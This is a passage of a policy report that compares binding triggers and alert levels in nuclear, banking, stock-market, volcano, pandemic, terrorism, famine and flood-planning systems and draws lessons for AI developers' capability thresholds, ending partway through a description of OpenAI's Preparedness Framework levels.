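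Drills test whether people can use the scheme in time. At least every two years, each plant holds an exercise in which staff receive invented readings and have to classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective actions. The regulator tracks how often they do this correctly and on time, and increases its oversight if the share falls below 90%. Drills are good at exposing slow decisions and wrong telephone numbers, but are a weaker test of whether the triggers would go off early enough in a real accident, because the people who write the scenario also choose the readings. No US plant has declared a General Emergency since the present classes took effect, so almost all the evidence about the highest level comes from exercises.

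### Five capital categories for banks

A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. If a bank has $100 million in loans and other assets and owes $94 million to depositors and lenders, its capital is $6 million, or 6% of its assets. If it then loses $3 million on bad loans, its capital falls to $3 million, about 3% of its remaining assets. Once the capital is gone, further losses fall on the depositors and lenders. In the United States, a federal insurance fund repays most depositors, so the fund loses less if regulators close a failing bank while it still has some capital.

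In the 1980s bank regulators often waited too long. *Bank Supervision*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 72 banks that had been struggling to meet the minimum capital standards at the start of 1988. GAO concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37 cases. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with the banks, which often left the problems unsolved.

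In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, a law that ties regulators' actions to a bank's capital. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) describes the law's five capital categories, and the figures below are those in force that year.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets weighted by risk | Capital as a share of all assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
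| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Regulators can limit deposits the bank obtains through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators can impose tougher measures, such as dismissing directors and managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Does not apply | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

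A third ratio works the same way. As with nuclear emergencies, the worst reading determines the category. In GAO's example, a bank with 9% on the first measure but 3.5% on the second is undercapitalised. A bank leaves the lower categories by raising its capital to at least the adequate level.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the law's first severe test. From January 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse. By the end of that period, 270 of them had failed, each at a loss to the insurance fund. Only 30 of the 569 were still open, adequately capitalised and off the regulators' list of problem banks. The fund fell from about $50 billion at the start of 2007 to a deficit of $21 billion at the end of 2009.

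*Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, found that regulators mostly applied the rules properly and closed critically undercapitalised banks promptly. But the rules relied on capital, which is a late signal. When a borrower stops paying, the bank may take months to record the loss, and its capital falls only then. By that time the bank may have few ways left to recover.

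GAO's data show how far capital lagged behind bad loans, which are mainly loans whose borrowers have fallen behind with their payments:

| First quarter of | Bad loans at banks that later failed, as a share of assets | Bad loans at healthy banks | Banks in the three lowest capital categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 2007 | 1.3% | 0.6% | 12 |
| 2008 | 4.5% | 1.3% | 22 |
| 2009 | 10.1% | 2.7% | 125 |

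In early 2008, the banks that later failed already had more than three times as many bad loans as healthy banks, but only 22 banks nationwide had capital low enough to trigger corrective action. Almost 300 banks failed in 2009 and 2010. Researchers had identified bad loans as an indicator in the 1990s, along with earnings and the share of assets a bank can sell quickly, so GAO did not choose it to fit the crisis. The crisis was therefore a fair test of these measures, and they gave one to two years' warning.

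The capital levels were also too close together for banks that declined quickly. Of the 270 banks that failed after corrective action, 108 had skipped the first level and were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when the process began. Nearly half failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised. Another 25 banks failed without reaching the lower categories, some because they suddenly ran out of cash while their capital still looked sufficient.

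Regulators had early warnings from other sources. They had put more than 80% of the failed banks on a watch list within the two years before failure, and the median bank on those lists had been there for 631 days. But no rule obliged them to act on a watch list, and the signal that did require a fixed response came late. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days. Congress had given regulators a second power in 1991, to demand corrections from banks with poor management or bad loans, but it was optional in practice and all but one agency rarely used it.

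To see how much the law helped, GAO compared losses at the 270 banks with losses at the 25 that had bypassed corrective action. The typical loss was 28% of assets at the 270 banks and 29% at the 25. After GAO adjusted for the banks' condition, corrective action appeared to reduce losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test because all 295 banks were subject to the same law. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and any failures this prevented don't appear in the comparison. The 90-day deadline also gives potential buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids.

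GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. Raising the capital thresholds would trigger some interventions earlier, but it would also affect more healthy banks, and capital would still fall later than other measures. An AI policy that requires action only after a test of the finished model also relies on a late signal. To fix this, the developer would have to tie a required action to an earlier signal, such as a checkpoint result.

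### Trading halts in stock markets

A market-wide circuit breaker stops all trading in shares when prices fall by a set amount in one day. It gives buyers time to appear before panicked sellers drive prices down further. The US version uses the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of 500 large companies, and measures its fall from the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Action |
|---|---|
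| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day. A group of exchanges and trading firms explains the mechanism in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). A central data system calculates the three trigger values each morning, then receives the index value once a second. If the index falls 7%, the system sends a message and the exchanges halt trading in more than 9,000 securities. Nobody has to judge whether the fall is justified. The halt also ends by a set procedure, in which each exchange holds an auction after 15 minutes to find a price at which trading can restart.

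Exchanges have changed the thresholds several times since introducing them in 1988, a year after the market lost 22.6% in a day. The first thresholds were fixed numbers of points on the Dow Jones index. As share prices rose over the years, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. In October 1997, even after the exchanges had raised the numbers, trading stopped after a fall of only 4.5%. Prices kept falling when it resumed, and within half an hour the second threshold closed the market for the day. The exchanges then switched to percentages, set at 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to stop trading in May 2010, when prices dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes. The present levels date from 2012. AI thresholds in fixed units, such as a given amount of training computation, can go out of date in the same way as the technology improves.

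The present levels were first triggered in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, when the 7% breaker tripped four times in ten days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

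The Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market. Every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices jumped around less. The group's members run and use the system, so their approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, but that people also traded more and bought the shares that had fallen furthest, and that overall the halts helped to stabilise the market. The effect of the four halts is hard to separate from other events that month, including an interest rate cut to nearly zero the day before the third halt. The 13% and 20% levels have not been tested in a real market fall.

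The stock exchanges test their market-wide trading halts four times a year. While preparing for a test in 2019, they found that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, the month they might have needed it. One step was still manual, because the futures exchange CME did not receive the automatic message. Its staff listened in on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute after each breach, and some 4,400 contracts were traded in the meantime.

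### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its own circuit breaker on the first trading day of 2016. A rise or fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, would stop trading for 15 minutes. A move of 7% would stop it for the rest of the day.

Both levels of China's circuit breaker were triggered on the first day. Trading stopped at about 1:13 p.m., according to the CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), and prices plunged again as soon as it resumed. Three days later the market closed after 13 minutes of trading, as Caixin reported in *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016). The government suspended the rule that evening. By then, share prices in Shanghai had fallen 12% since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies.

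The likely mechanism is the magnet effect, in which a limit draws prices towards it. Suppose the index has fallen 5% and trading has just resumed after the first halt. A further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so a shareholder who might need cash before then has a reason to sell at once, even if she would otherwise have waited. Her sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which gives other shareholders a stronger reason to sell. The Conversation described this incentive at the time, and analysts quoted by Fortune (2016) said the two levels were too low and too close together.

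A spokesman for the Chinese regulator said the rule was not the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Prices might well have fallen anyway, and researchers disagree about how much the limit added to the fall. The Chinese experience led a US advisory subcommittee to suggest in 2016 that the first level be raised to 10%. In March 2020, however, the US limits did not seem to deepen the falls. The index stopped falling at different points on different days, without being drawn to 13%, and a study promoted by the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts, according to Global Trading.

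The two designs differ in what a seller stands to lose from a second halt. After the first US halt, prices must fall another six percentage points to trigger a second, which lasts only 15 minutes. In China, the second halt was two percentage points away and closed the market for the day. The American rule of 1997 had the same flaw, and officials suspected that it had also added to the selling.

An AI developer could face a similar incentive. If the next test result might force it to stop training or delay a release, it has a reason to finish the run or launch the model before the test. Spacing the levels widely would help. So would a first level that requires only a mild step, such as more frequent testing, because the developer would gain little by rushing to avoid it.

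### Conditions that AI lacks

Stock market circuit breakers can be automatic because a published method recalculates the S&P 500 every second and no company can dispute the result. Frontier AI has no comparable measurement. METR needs a week or more to measure one model's time horizon, and GPT-6 Astra would have passed an 80% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and missed it with another. Banks are a closer comparison, since they report their own capital every quarter and can delay admitting losses, but regulators can at least send in examiners to check.

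People also know more about what the readings mean in these fields than in AI. Engineers can trace how a loss of power leads to damaged fuel, even though they have seen few such accidents. GAO had 295 bank failures to test its indicators against. No such record links benchmark scores to harm from AI, so a rigid rule for AI is more likely to force the wrong action.

All three systems also depend on legal authority over everyone involved. The nuclear regulator can withhold a licence, bank regulators can close a bank, and the exchanges halt together. If only one exchange had stopped trading in March 2020, sellers could have gone to another. A developer that pauses alone is in the same position as that exchange, and the United States has no regulator that licenses frontier models.

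Finally, each system has a fairly safe state to fall back on. Trading resumes after 15 minutes with little lost, and insured depositors get their money when a bank closes. A stopped training run is similarly easy to restart. Withdrawing a released model is harder, and impossible once its weights are public.

A developer can create some of these conditions for itself. It can name the harness, the settings and the test dates along with each threshold, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the score. It can have someone outside the team that wants to release the model declare the alert level by a set deadline. It can also rehearse with invented test results, as nuclear plants do with invented instrument readings.

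## Alert levels that inform a decision, from volcanoes to famine

The rules for banks, nuclear plants and stock exchanges work because someone has authority over everyone who must act. Where nobody has that authority, or where the right action differs from place to place, an alert level usually shows how serious the danger is, and governments, companies and households decide what to do. Warnings about volcanoes, pandemics, terrorism and famine have mostly worked this way. Their history explains why some aid agencies now decide part of the response in advance.

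### Words for the ground, colours for the air

On 15 December 1989, a Boeing 747 flew through ash from Mount Redoubt in Alaska and lost power in all four engines. It dropped 4 kilometres before they restarted, only a kilometre above the nearby peaks. The Alaska Volcano Observatory needed a simple way to tell airlines what the volcano was doing, and its head proposed four colours. As Fearnley and Beaven recount in *Volcano alert level systems* (2018), staff at a meeting expanded the idea into a grid of six rows and six columns to satisfy every specialist. The observatory later went back to four colours.

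Since 2006, the US Geological Survey (USGS) has used the same alert system at all its volcano observatories. The system uses a one-word alert level for people on the ground and a colour code for aviation.

| Ground | Aviation | State of the volcano |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Green | Typical background activity |
| Advisory | Yellow | Unrest above the known background level |
| Watch | Orange | Growing unrest and a higher chance of eruption, or an eruption that poses limited hazards |
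| Warning | Red | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected |

The ground alert level and the aviation colour code usually change together, but they can differ. If lava flows towards a town and produces little ash, the alert level is Warning and the colour is Orange. If ash drifts into flight routes without falling on any community, the alert level is Watch and the colour is Red. In these cases, a single scale would mislead either people on the ground or pilots. An AI developer has a similar reason to keep separate levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

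On its maps, USGS labels a quiet volcano "Unassigned" rather than "Normal" if there are too few instruments nearby to confirm that it is quiet. The volcano returns to "Unassigned" after an eruption. The equivalent in AI would be a model that nobody has properly tested for a dangerous skill. A developer with only two categories, above and below the threshold, will tend to put such a model in the lower one.

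According to *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006), volcano alert levels alone don't tell people enough to choose an action, so the observatories send details with every change of level. Fearnley and Beaven reached a similar conclusion from interviews at the five US observatories between 2007 and 2009. The level drew people's attention, but they relied on telephone calls, meetings and maps to work out what to do. Fearnley and Beaven also respond to a proposal to replace alert levels with published probabilities and keep scientists out of the decision. They doubt that the scientists' role can be separated so neatly from the decision-makers', because scientists need to know how people will use a warning to make it useful.

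Some other countries attach actions to their alert levels. *VALID*, a database from the international association of volcanologists (IAVCEI), covers 92 alert-level systems in 32 countries. About 29% of these systems tie their levels to evacuations, closures or limits on land use. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, for example, the level determines who may enter each zone around the volcano.

### How often the level rose before the eruption

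An alert level can inform a decision only if it rises in time. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) checked this for 194 eruptions in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. In about one in five cases, the observatory raised the level before the eruption and kept it raised. In 39% of cases it raised the level only after the eruption began, and in another 39% it never changed the level. In the remaining 3% it raised the level but lowered it again too soon.

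Observatories did better with large eruptions, raising the alert level beforehand in about 30% of cases. A third of all their alerts were for unrest that did not lead to an eruption. Winson and colleagues consider these alerts appropriate because the unrest was real, and counting them as accurate raises the share of accurate alerts to 55%.

Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018) examined one observatory in more detail in *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*. Most of them worked at the observatory, so the paper is partly a self-assessment, though an unflattering one.

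| Eruptions in Alaska, 1989–2017 | Number | Warning came first |
|---|---|---|
| Without a working seismic network | 32 | 2 |
| With a working seismic network | 21 | 7 |
| – larger eruptions among these 21 | 10 | 6 |
| – smaller eruptions among these 21 | 11 | 1 |

The observatory did best with large eruptions at volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years, giving advance warning of all four that occurred at monitored volcanoes. Volcanoes that erupt every few years often gave no sign that the instruments could detect. The three volcanoes with a perfect record each had a seismometer within 2.5 kilometres of the vent, while at three others with a patchy record the nearest was more than 4 kilometres away. The volcanoes also produce different kinds of magma, so distance may not be the whole explanation, but changing the threshold could not have produced a warning where the instruments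 recorded no signal.

Cameron and colleagues also examined the observatory's 31 initial changes from Green to Yellow at monitored volcanoes. Six came before an eruption, and eight came after one had started. The other 17 were followed by no eruption, or by an event too small or remote to confirm.

Whether those 17 count as failures depends on what Yellow is for. The observatory uses it to tell airlines that a volcano is restless, and in those cases it was. If Yellow had automatically closed the airspace, more than half the closures would have been followed by no eruption or only an unconfirmed one. Red means that an eruption is under way or about to begin, and the observatory has given only one false alarm at that level, which Cameron and colleagues count as one event although it involved two warnings. In October and November 1992, the observatory warned that a large eruption of Mount Spurr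 was likely within 24 to 48 hours, but neither eruption came.

An observatory's warning record can easily look better than it should if a volcano's alert level stays raised for long periods. Mount Cleveland has few instruments and erupts so often that the observatory leaves it at Yellow or Orange for months or years, so its eruptions tend to begin with the level already raised. Cameron and colleagues treated 12 of these eruptions as a single long one so that the observatory would not get credit for 12 forecasts. A permanently raised level can't miss an eruption, but it gives people no reason to be more alert on one day than another.

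### Japan's levels come with instructions

The Japan Meteorological Agency uses five volcanic alert levels, each with an area of danger and a recommended action. Local councils of officials and scientists agree on these beforehand, along with hazard maps and the timing of evacuations. At level 2, the danger area is around the crater. At level 3, people must keep away from the volcano, and elderly residents prepare to leave if necessary.

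The agency raises and lowers the level strictly by published criteria. In *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities*, Takagi and Yamasato explain how it chooses them. Suppose a volcano has erupted three times, and the busiest days before those eruptions had 60, 70 and 30 earthquakes. The agency would set level 2 at 30 earthquakes a day, so that no eruption like the earlier ones could come without a warning. If the volcano also once had 40 earthquakes in a day without erupting, the agency would keep the criterion at 30 and accept some false alarms.

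That method needs records of past eruptions, but nobody has observed an eruption at about half the volcanoes in the scheme. For those volcanoes, the agency may borrow the criteria of a similar volcano. Failing that, it may declare level 2 when a reading is more abnormal than any on record. AI developers are in much the same position with capabilities that have never caused serious harm.

In 2014 Mount Ontake erupted after weaker warning signs than it had shown before its 2007 eruption. The agency had not raised the alert level, and 63 people died. It then reviewed the criteria for every volcano and began publishing revised versions in 2016. In August 2019 Mount Asama, which Japanese scientists have watched since 1911, erupted twice without its usual warning signs. Researchers traced these small eruptions to a partly blocked conduit, and in 2024 the agency added criteria for that case. Both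 revisions were sensible, but the agency made each one only after the old criteria had missed an eruption.

Takagi and Yamasato, one of whom works at the agency, also calculated a threat score for each volcano, which is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, missed eruptions and false alarms. The average was 0.20, or roughly one correct warning for every four failures of either kind. Asama scored 0.40. Attaching instructions to an alert level makes it easier to follow but doesn't improve the forecast.

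### Phase 6 and swine flu

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) used six phases to describe the progress of a new influenza virus. Phase 4 required sustained outbreaks in at least one community, phase 5 required them in two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6 required them in another region as well. None of these criteria measured how ill people became.

WHO raised its alert for swine flu, caused by a new H1N1 virus, to phase 5 within days in late April 2009 and declared phase 6 on 11 June. The declaration met the criteria because the virus was spreading on several continents. But WHO judged the pandemic moderate in severity, and most patients recovered without medical care.

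The WHO phases measured how far a disease had spread. Many governments had tied their national plans to these phases with a much deadlier disease in mind, so spread alone triggered actions that made sense only if the disease was also severe. Some had contracts with vaccine manufacturers that took effect when WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses and later cancelled 50 million of them, after one dose per person proved sufficient and many people declined it.

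In its 2013 guidance, WHO stopped tying national measures to the global pandemic phase. It reduced the six phases to four (interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition) and advised each country to base its measures on its own assessment of the risk, including severity. A country with only a few mild cases no longer had to follow the global phase. But the change also made it easier for a hesitant government to wait, because no particular action followed from the global phase.

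COVID-19 showed how harmful waiting can be. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest formal alarm at the time, on 30 January 2020. Many governments took strong measures only in March, around the time WHO's director-general began calling the outbreak a pandemic. The word "pandemic" had no legal force under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs emergency declarations.

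Since 19 September 2025, the amended regulations have included a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general can declare one for a communicable disease that already counts as an international emergency and meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
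- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action

Unlike the 2009 phases, the new criteria cover consequences as well as spread. They also allow WHO to act when the risk is high, before hospitals are full. The declaration gives governments a clearer signal, but each government still decides whether to take measures such as closing schools or buying vaccines.

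### A colour code that never reached green

The US government introduced a colour code for terrorism in March 2002, after the attacks of 11 September. Its five levels ran from green (low risk) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe). In nine years the national level moved only between yellow and orange. The government used red once, for flights from Britain in August 2006, after police there uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

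Federal agencies had to take protective measures at each level, but states, cities and companies could decide for themselves. The public learned very little from a change of colour, which did not show whether the danger was in their own city or across the country, or when it would pass. When the level rose to orange in February 2003, officials suggested that households keep duct tape and plastic sheeting in case of a chemical attack, and shops sold out.

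The scale had no measurable criteria for raising or lowering the level. An official who lowered it also risked blame if an attack followed and could expect little credit if none did. Even if every rise had been justified, this imbalance would probably have kept the level high. AI developers could run into the same problem if they set criteria for raising an alert level but not for lowering it.

In April 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced the colour code with alerts about particular threats. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of one that is credible, specific and impending. Each alert gives the available details, recommends what people should do, and has an expiry date. It lapses unless officials extend it, whereas a colour level stayed in force until they lowered it.

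The threshold for the new alerts was so high that by December 2015 the department had never issued one. It then added a bulletin for more general trends, which brought back some of the vagueness it had tried to remove. An expiry date would suit an AI warning based on a forecast, because someone would have to check the forecast against newer models before renewing it. An expiry date on a safeguard would be dangerous, because a model doesn't lose a skill when the alert expires.

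### Repeated warnings in Somalia

The food crisis in Somalia shows what can happen when warnings are good but nobody has to act on them. From August 2010 two monitoring services, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a unit run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, warned that poor rains were likely. The rains at the end of the year failed, and in early 2011 the services warned that famine was possible if the next rains failed too. Those rains were also poor. The services issued dozens of bulletins and briefings over the period, but little extra aid followed.

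On 20 July 2011 the UN declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia, and donations rose sharply. The crisis killed about a quarter of a million people, roughly half of them children under five, and many had died before the declaration.

A famine declaration is a lagging indicator by design. It generally requires that at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, that more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and that more than two people in 10,000 die each day, which is more than 100 deaths a day in a region of half a million people. The strict definition keeps the term credible, but donors who wait for a declaration respond only once people are dying in large numbers.

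The donors had reasons to hesitate. Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, controlled much of the south and had banned several aid agencies. The World Food Programme had suspended most of its work there in January 2010, and American organisations feared prosecution under anti-terrorism laws if aid reached the group. A forecast could also be wrong, and a donor would then have spent money on a famine that never came. Donors could expect better information with each month they waited, but the people harmed by the delay had no part in the decision.

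### Money that moves with the forecast

Forecast-based financing is meant to remove that wait. A fund sets money aside for a particular hazard and releases it when a forecast passes an agreed value. The Red Cross and Red Crescent developed the approach in pilot projects during the 2010s, and their international federation opened a dedicated fund for it in 2018.

Planners first list the actions that people can finish between the forecast and the disaster. If a flood forecast is reliable five days ahead, a task that takes two weeks is useless unless it starts on an earlier forecast. They then use records of past forecasts and floods to choose a trigger value that would have caught most of the serious floods without too many payments for floods that never came. They write down who will do each task and what it will cost. The fund approves the whole plan in advance, so when the forecast passes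 the trigger value, staff don't have to write an appeal or wait for donors to meet.

The cost-loss rule gives the trigger value. If helping a household prepare costs $50 and averts $150 in losses, up to two-thirds of the payments could be in vain and the programme would still cover its costs on average. Agreeing on this beforehand also protects the staff, because a payment before a flood that doesn't come is an expected cost of the plan.

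In Bangladesh in July 2020, the United Nations used two triggers for its response to floods on the Jamuna river. A forecast about ten days ahead started the preparations, and a more reliable one five days ahead released the aid. The UN's emergency fund provided $5.2 million for cash, animal feed, waterproof storage drums and hygiene kits. Researchers later found that households that received the cash were less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood than households that received none. This comparison is weaker evidence that early money does more good than the same money a few weeks later.

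Such a fund would have only partly helped in Somalia. It could have removed the wait for money, and with a plan in place, donors would have had to settle the legal questions about al-Shabaab beforehand. But it could not have made the south safe for aid workers. The method works best for hazards with a long record of forecasts, such as floods and storms. It still accounts for a small share of humanitarian spending.

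### The argument for binding triggers

Behind forecast-based financing, as behind the bank and nuclear rules, is a general argument for fixing responses in advance. It has four premises:

- People under pressure delay.
- They can specify the relevant states beforehand.
- They know the right action in each state.
- Nobody can simply rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

If all four are true, a binding rule should lead to better results than judgement on the day. Evidence from the alert systems supports some of the four much better than others.

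The evidence is strongest that people respond to warnings too late. Donors in Somalia delayed despite almost a year of warnings, and American bank regulators in the 1980s put off acting against failing banks. People under pressure can also overreact, as some governments did in 2009 when they bought vaccine for a severe pandemic. A rule can guard against both errors if it was written with the right event in mind. It can't help when no warning comes, as happened with two-thirds of eruptions at monitored volcanoes in Alaska.

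Specifying the states beforehand is harder. River levels and daily earthquake counts are easy to define, but the American colour code never had such criteria. WHO's phase 6 did, but they left out severity, which governments most needed to know. Precise criteria can make this kind of mistake worse, because a government can follow a precise rule without asking whether it fits. The eruptions of Ontake and Asama show that even criteria based on a volcano's own history can miss the next eruption. AI developers have far less history to go on, and their models change faster than volcanoes do.

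Planners can be more confident in some responses to a warning than in others. Giving households cash before a flood is a safe choice because each household can spend it on what it needs, and the planners don't have to foresee the details. Evacuating a town is harder to judge because the right moment depends on the wind, the roads and the people who can't leave on their own. An AI developer could repeat its tests, restrict access to the weights and inform the authorities after almost any serious warning and rarely regret it. Whether it should stop training is much less clear, and depends partly on what its competitors do.

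Whether anyone can rewrite a rule depends mostly on who wrote it. Banks and nuclear plants can't change their triggers on their own, but a company that writes its own rule can, as Anthropic did with its safety policy in 2026. But a rule that nobody can change would also be dangerous, because the Japanese criteria and the WHO phases both needed correcting. The timing of a change matters more than whether one is made. Japan revised its criteria after they had failed, whereas a developer that raises a threshold a week before its model crosses it has avoided the rule. Red Cross plans address this by running for a fixed term, usually up to five years, after which the national society revises them. A developer could similarly announce that any loosening of a threshold will apply only from the model after next.

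The argument is therefore strong for early, inexpensive actions, where a mistake does little harm and delay is the main danger. It is weaker for drastic actions, because a badly specified state or the wrong action can do serious damage.

### RAND's case against trip wires

The most direct objection to binding triggers for AI comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. It examines how governments should prepare for AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

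Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments follow indicators in five areas:

- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- the automation of AI research
- economic effects
- investment in computation
- skills that matter for national security

Sarma and colleagues caution against treating any indicator as a trip wire that automatically sets off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any of these milestones. The paper attributes this partly to the fact that capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts dispute a threshold's significance when a model reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues see the value of indicators in regular assessment and a common vocabulary,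 "not in pre-committing to specific responses".

The history of ignored milestones is weak evidence for this conclusion, because no government had tied a response to them. That history shows what happens to indicators without binding triggers. Somalia's famine bulletins were also ignored, and aid agencies drew the opposite conclusion from that.

The point about specification is much stronger. A rule tied to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, would have started an argument about which harness to use. Passing a professional examination also turned out to be a weaker sign of a model's usefulness at work than many people had assumed. A government that had tied a major intervention to that milestone would probably have intervened too early and might have been slower to trust the next indicator.

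Acting too early also does harm. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, limits on AI tools that defend computer networks, and research that nobody pursues. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never made. Anyone who sets a binding trigger needs some estimate of them, though they are about as hard to quantify as the harm the trigger is meant to prevent.

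Sarma and colleagues still recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, and give two examples. If AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research, governments would have to revise any plan that assumes slow progress. Both would be hard to measure. Projects of several weeks are far longer than anything METR could reliably measure in May 2026, and AI companies may be reluctant to publish how much of their research is automated. But a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary review, so these triggers can tolerate much more measurement error than one that halts a training run.

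The response should also match the kind of evidence. Security measures should be based on a model's demonstrated capabilities, even before its release. Help for displaced workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, but governments need years to set up retraining programmes and unemployment insurance that can expand quickly. They therefore have to start preparing well before those effects appear, even if they decide later whether to provide the help.

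### Dutch flood policy

Dutch planners have spent more than a decade working out how to prepare in this way. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise this century. Building for the worst case now might waste billions of euros, but a large flood defence takes decades to plan and build, so the government could run out of time if it waited for certainty.

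In adaptive planning, planners begin with the current defences and ask under what conditions each would stop being good enough. A storm barrier, for example, might cope with a certain rise in sea level but not with more. They call this limit a tipping point, and it corresponds to a critical threshold. They then subtract the time needed to build a replacement to find the earlier point at which someone has to decide.

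Signposts are measurements that show how close such a decision is. In the Netherlands they include sea level, extreme river flows and new research on melting ice sheets. A group of experts follows them and tells the government when the assumptions behind the plan may no longer hold.

In the meantime, the government spends money to keep options open. It reserves land beside some rivers so that it can move the dikes back later. It adds sand to the coast every year and can add more if the sea rises faster. It has decided to keep the winter level of the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, unchanged until 2050, but may raise it by up to 30 centimetres after that.

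A signpost prompts the government to reconsider the choice, with the options ready and the latest evidence available, but it doesn't start construction by itself. The government has much less discretion over whether to hold the review. A law in force since 2012 requires a national delta programme with its own commissioner and fund. The government reports to parliament every year and reconsiders the main decisions every six years.

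The same country leaves one flood decision to a computer. The Maeslant barrier, a pair of enormous gates near Rotterdam, closes automatically when the forecast water level in the city exceeds 3 metres above the national reference level, as it did in a storm for the first time in December 2023. Automation suits this decision because the measurement is clear, there are only hours to act, and the gates open again after the storm, so a needless closure does little more than delay some ships. Replacing the barrier would cost billions and shape the region for a century, so the Dutch review that decision rather than automate it.

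Adaptive planning thus meets RAND's objection while still allowing advance commitments. A government or developer can fix the signposts, review dates and preparations, and leave open only the choice that depends on unforeseeable circumstances. It can still tie warnings to automatic responses that are quick and easy to undo, such as restricting staff access to a model while evaluators repeat a test.

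The Dutch timetable would be far too slow for AI. The sea rises by a few centimetres in the six years between reviews, while a capability that doubles every four months would grow eightfold in a year. A review can also become a way to delay, as the donors' deliberations over Somalia did. A developer could limit that risk by setting a deadline of a few days and naming the action that takes effect if nobody reaches a decision. If the default were to keep the model away from most staff, a manager who wanted to continue would have to justify doing so and sign the decision.

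## Levels and responses that AI developers set in advance

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published capability levels and the safeguards that go with them. Managers decide whether a model has reached a level, usually after weighing several tests and expert opinions. This makes the frameworks more like a volcano observatory's alert levels, which scientists set by judgment, than a stock exchange's trading halts, which are automatic. OpenAI first had to apply its highest level in the summer of 2026.

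### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure it and can see how it might lead to harm that is severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to repair. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

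Each kind of capability has two levels. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented one.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making one without human help |
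| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automates the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

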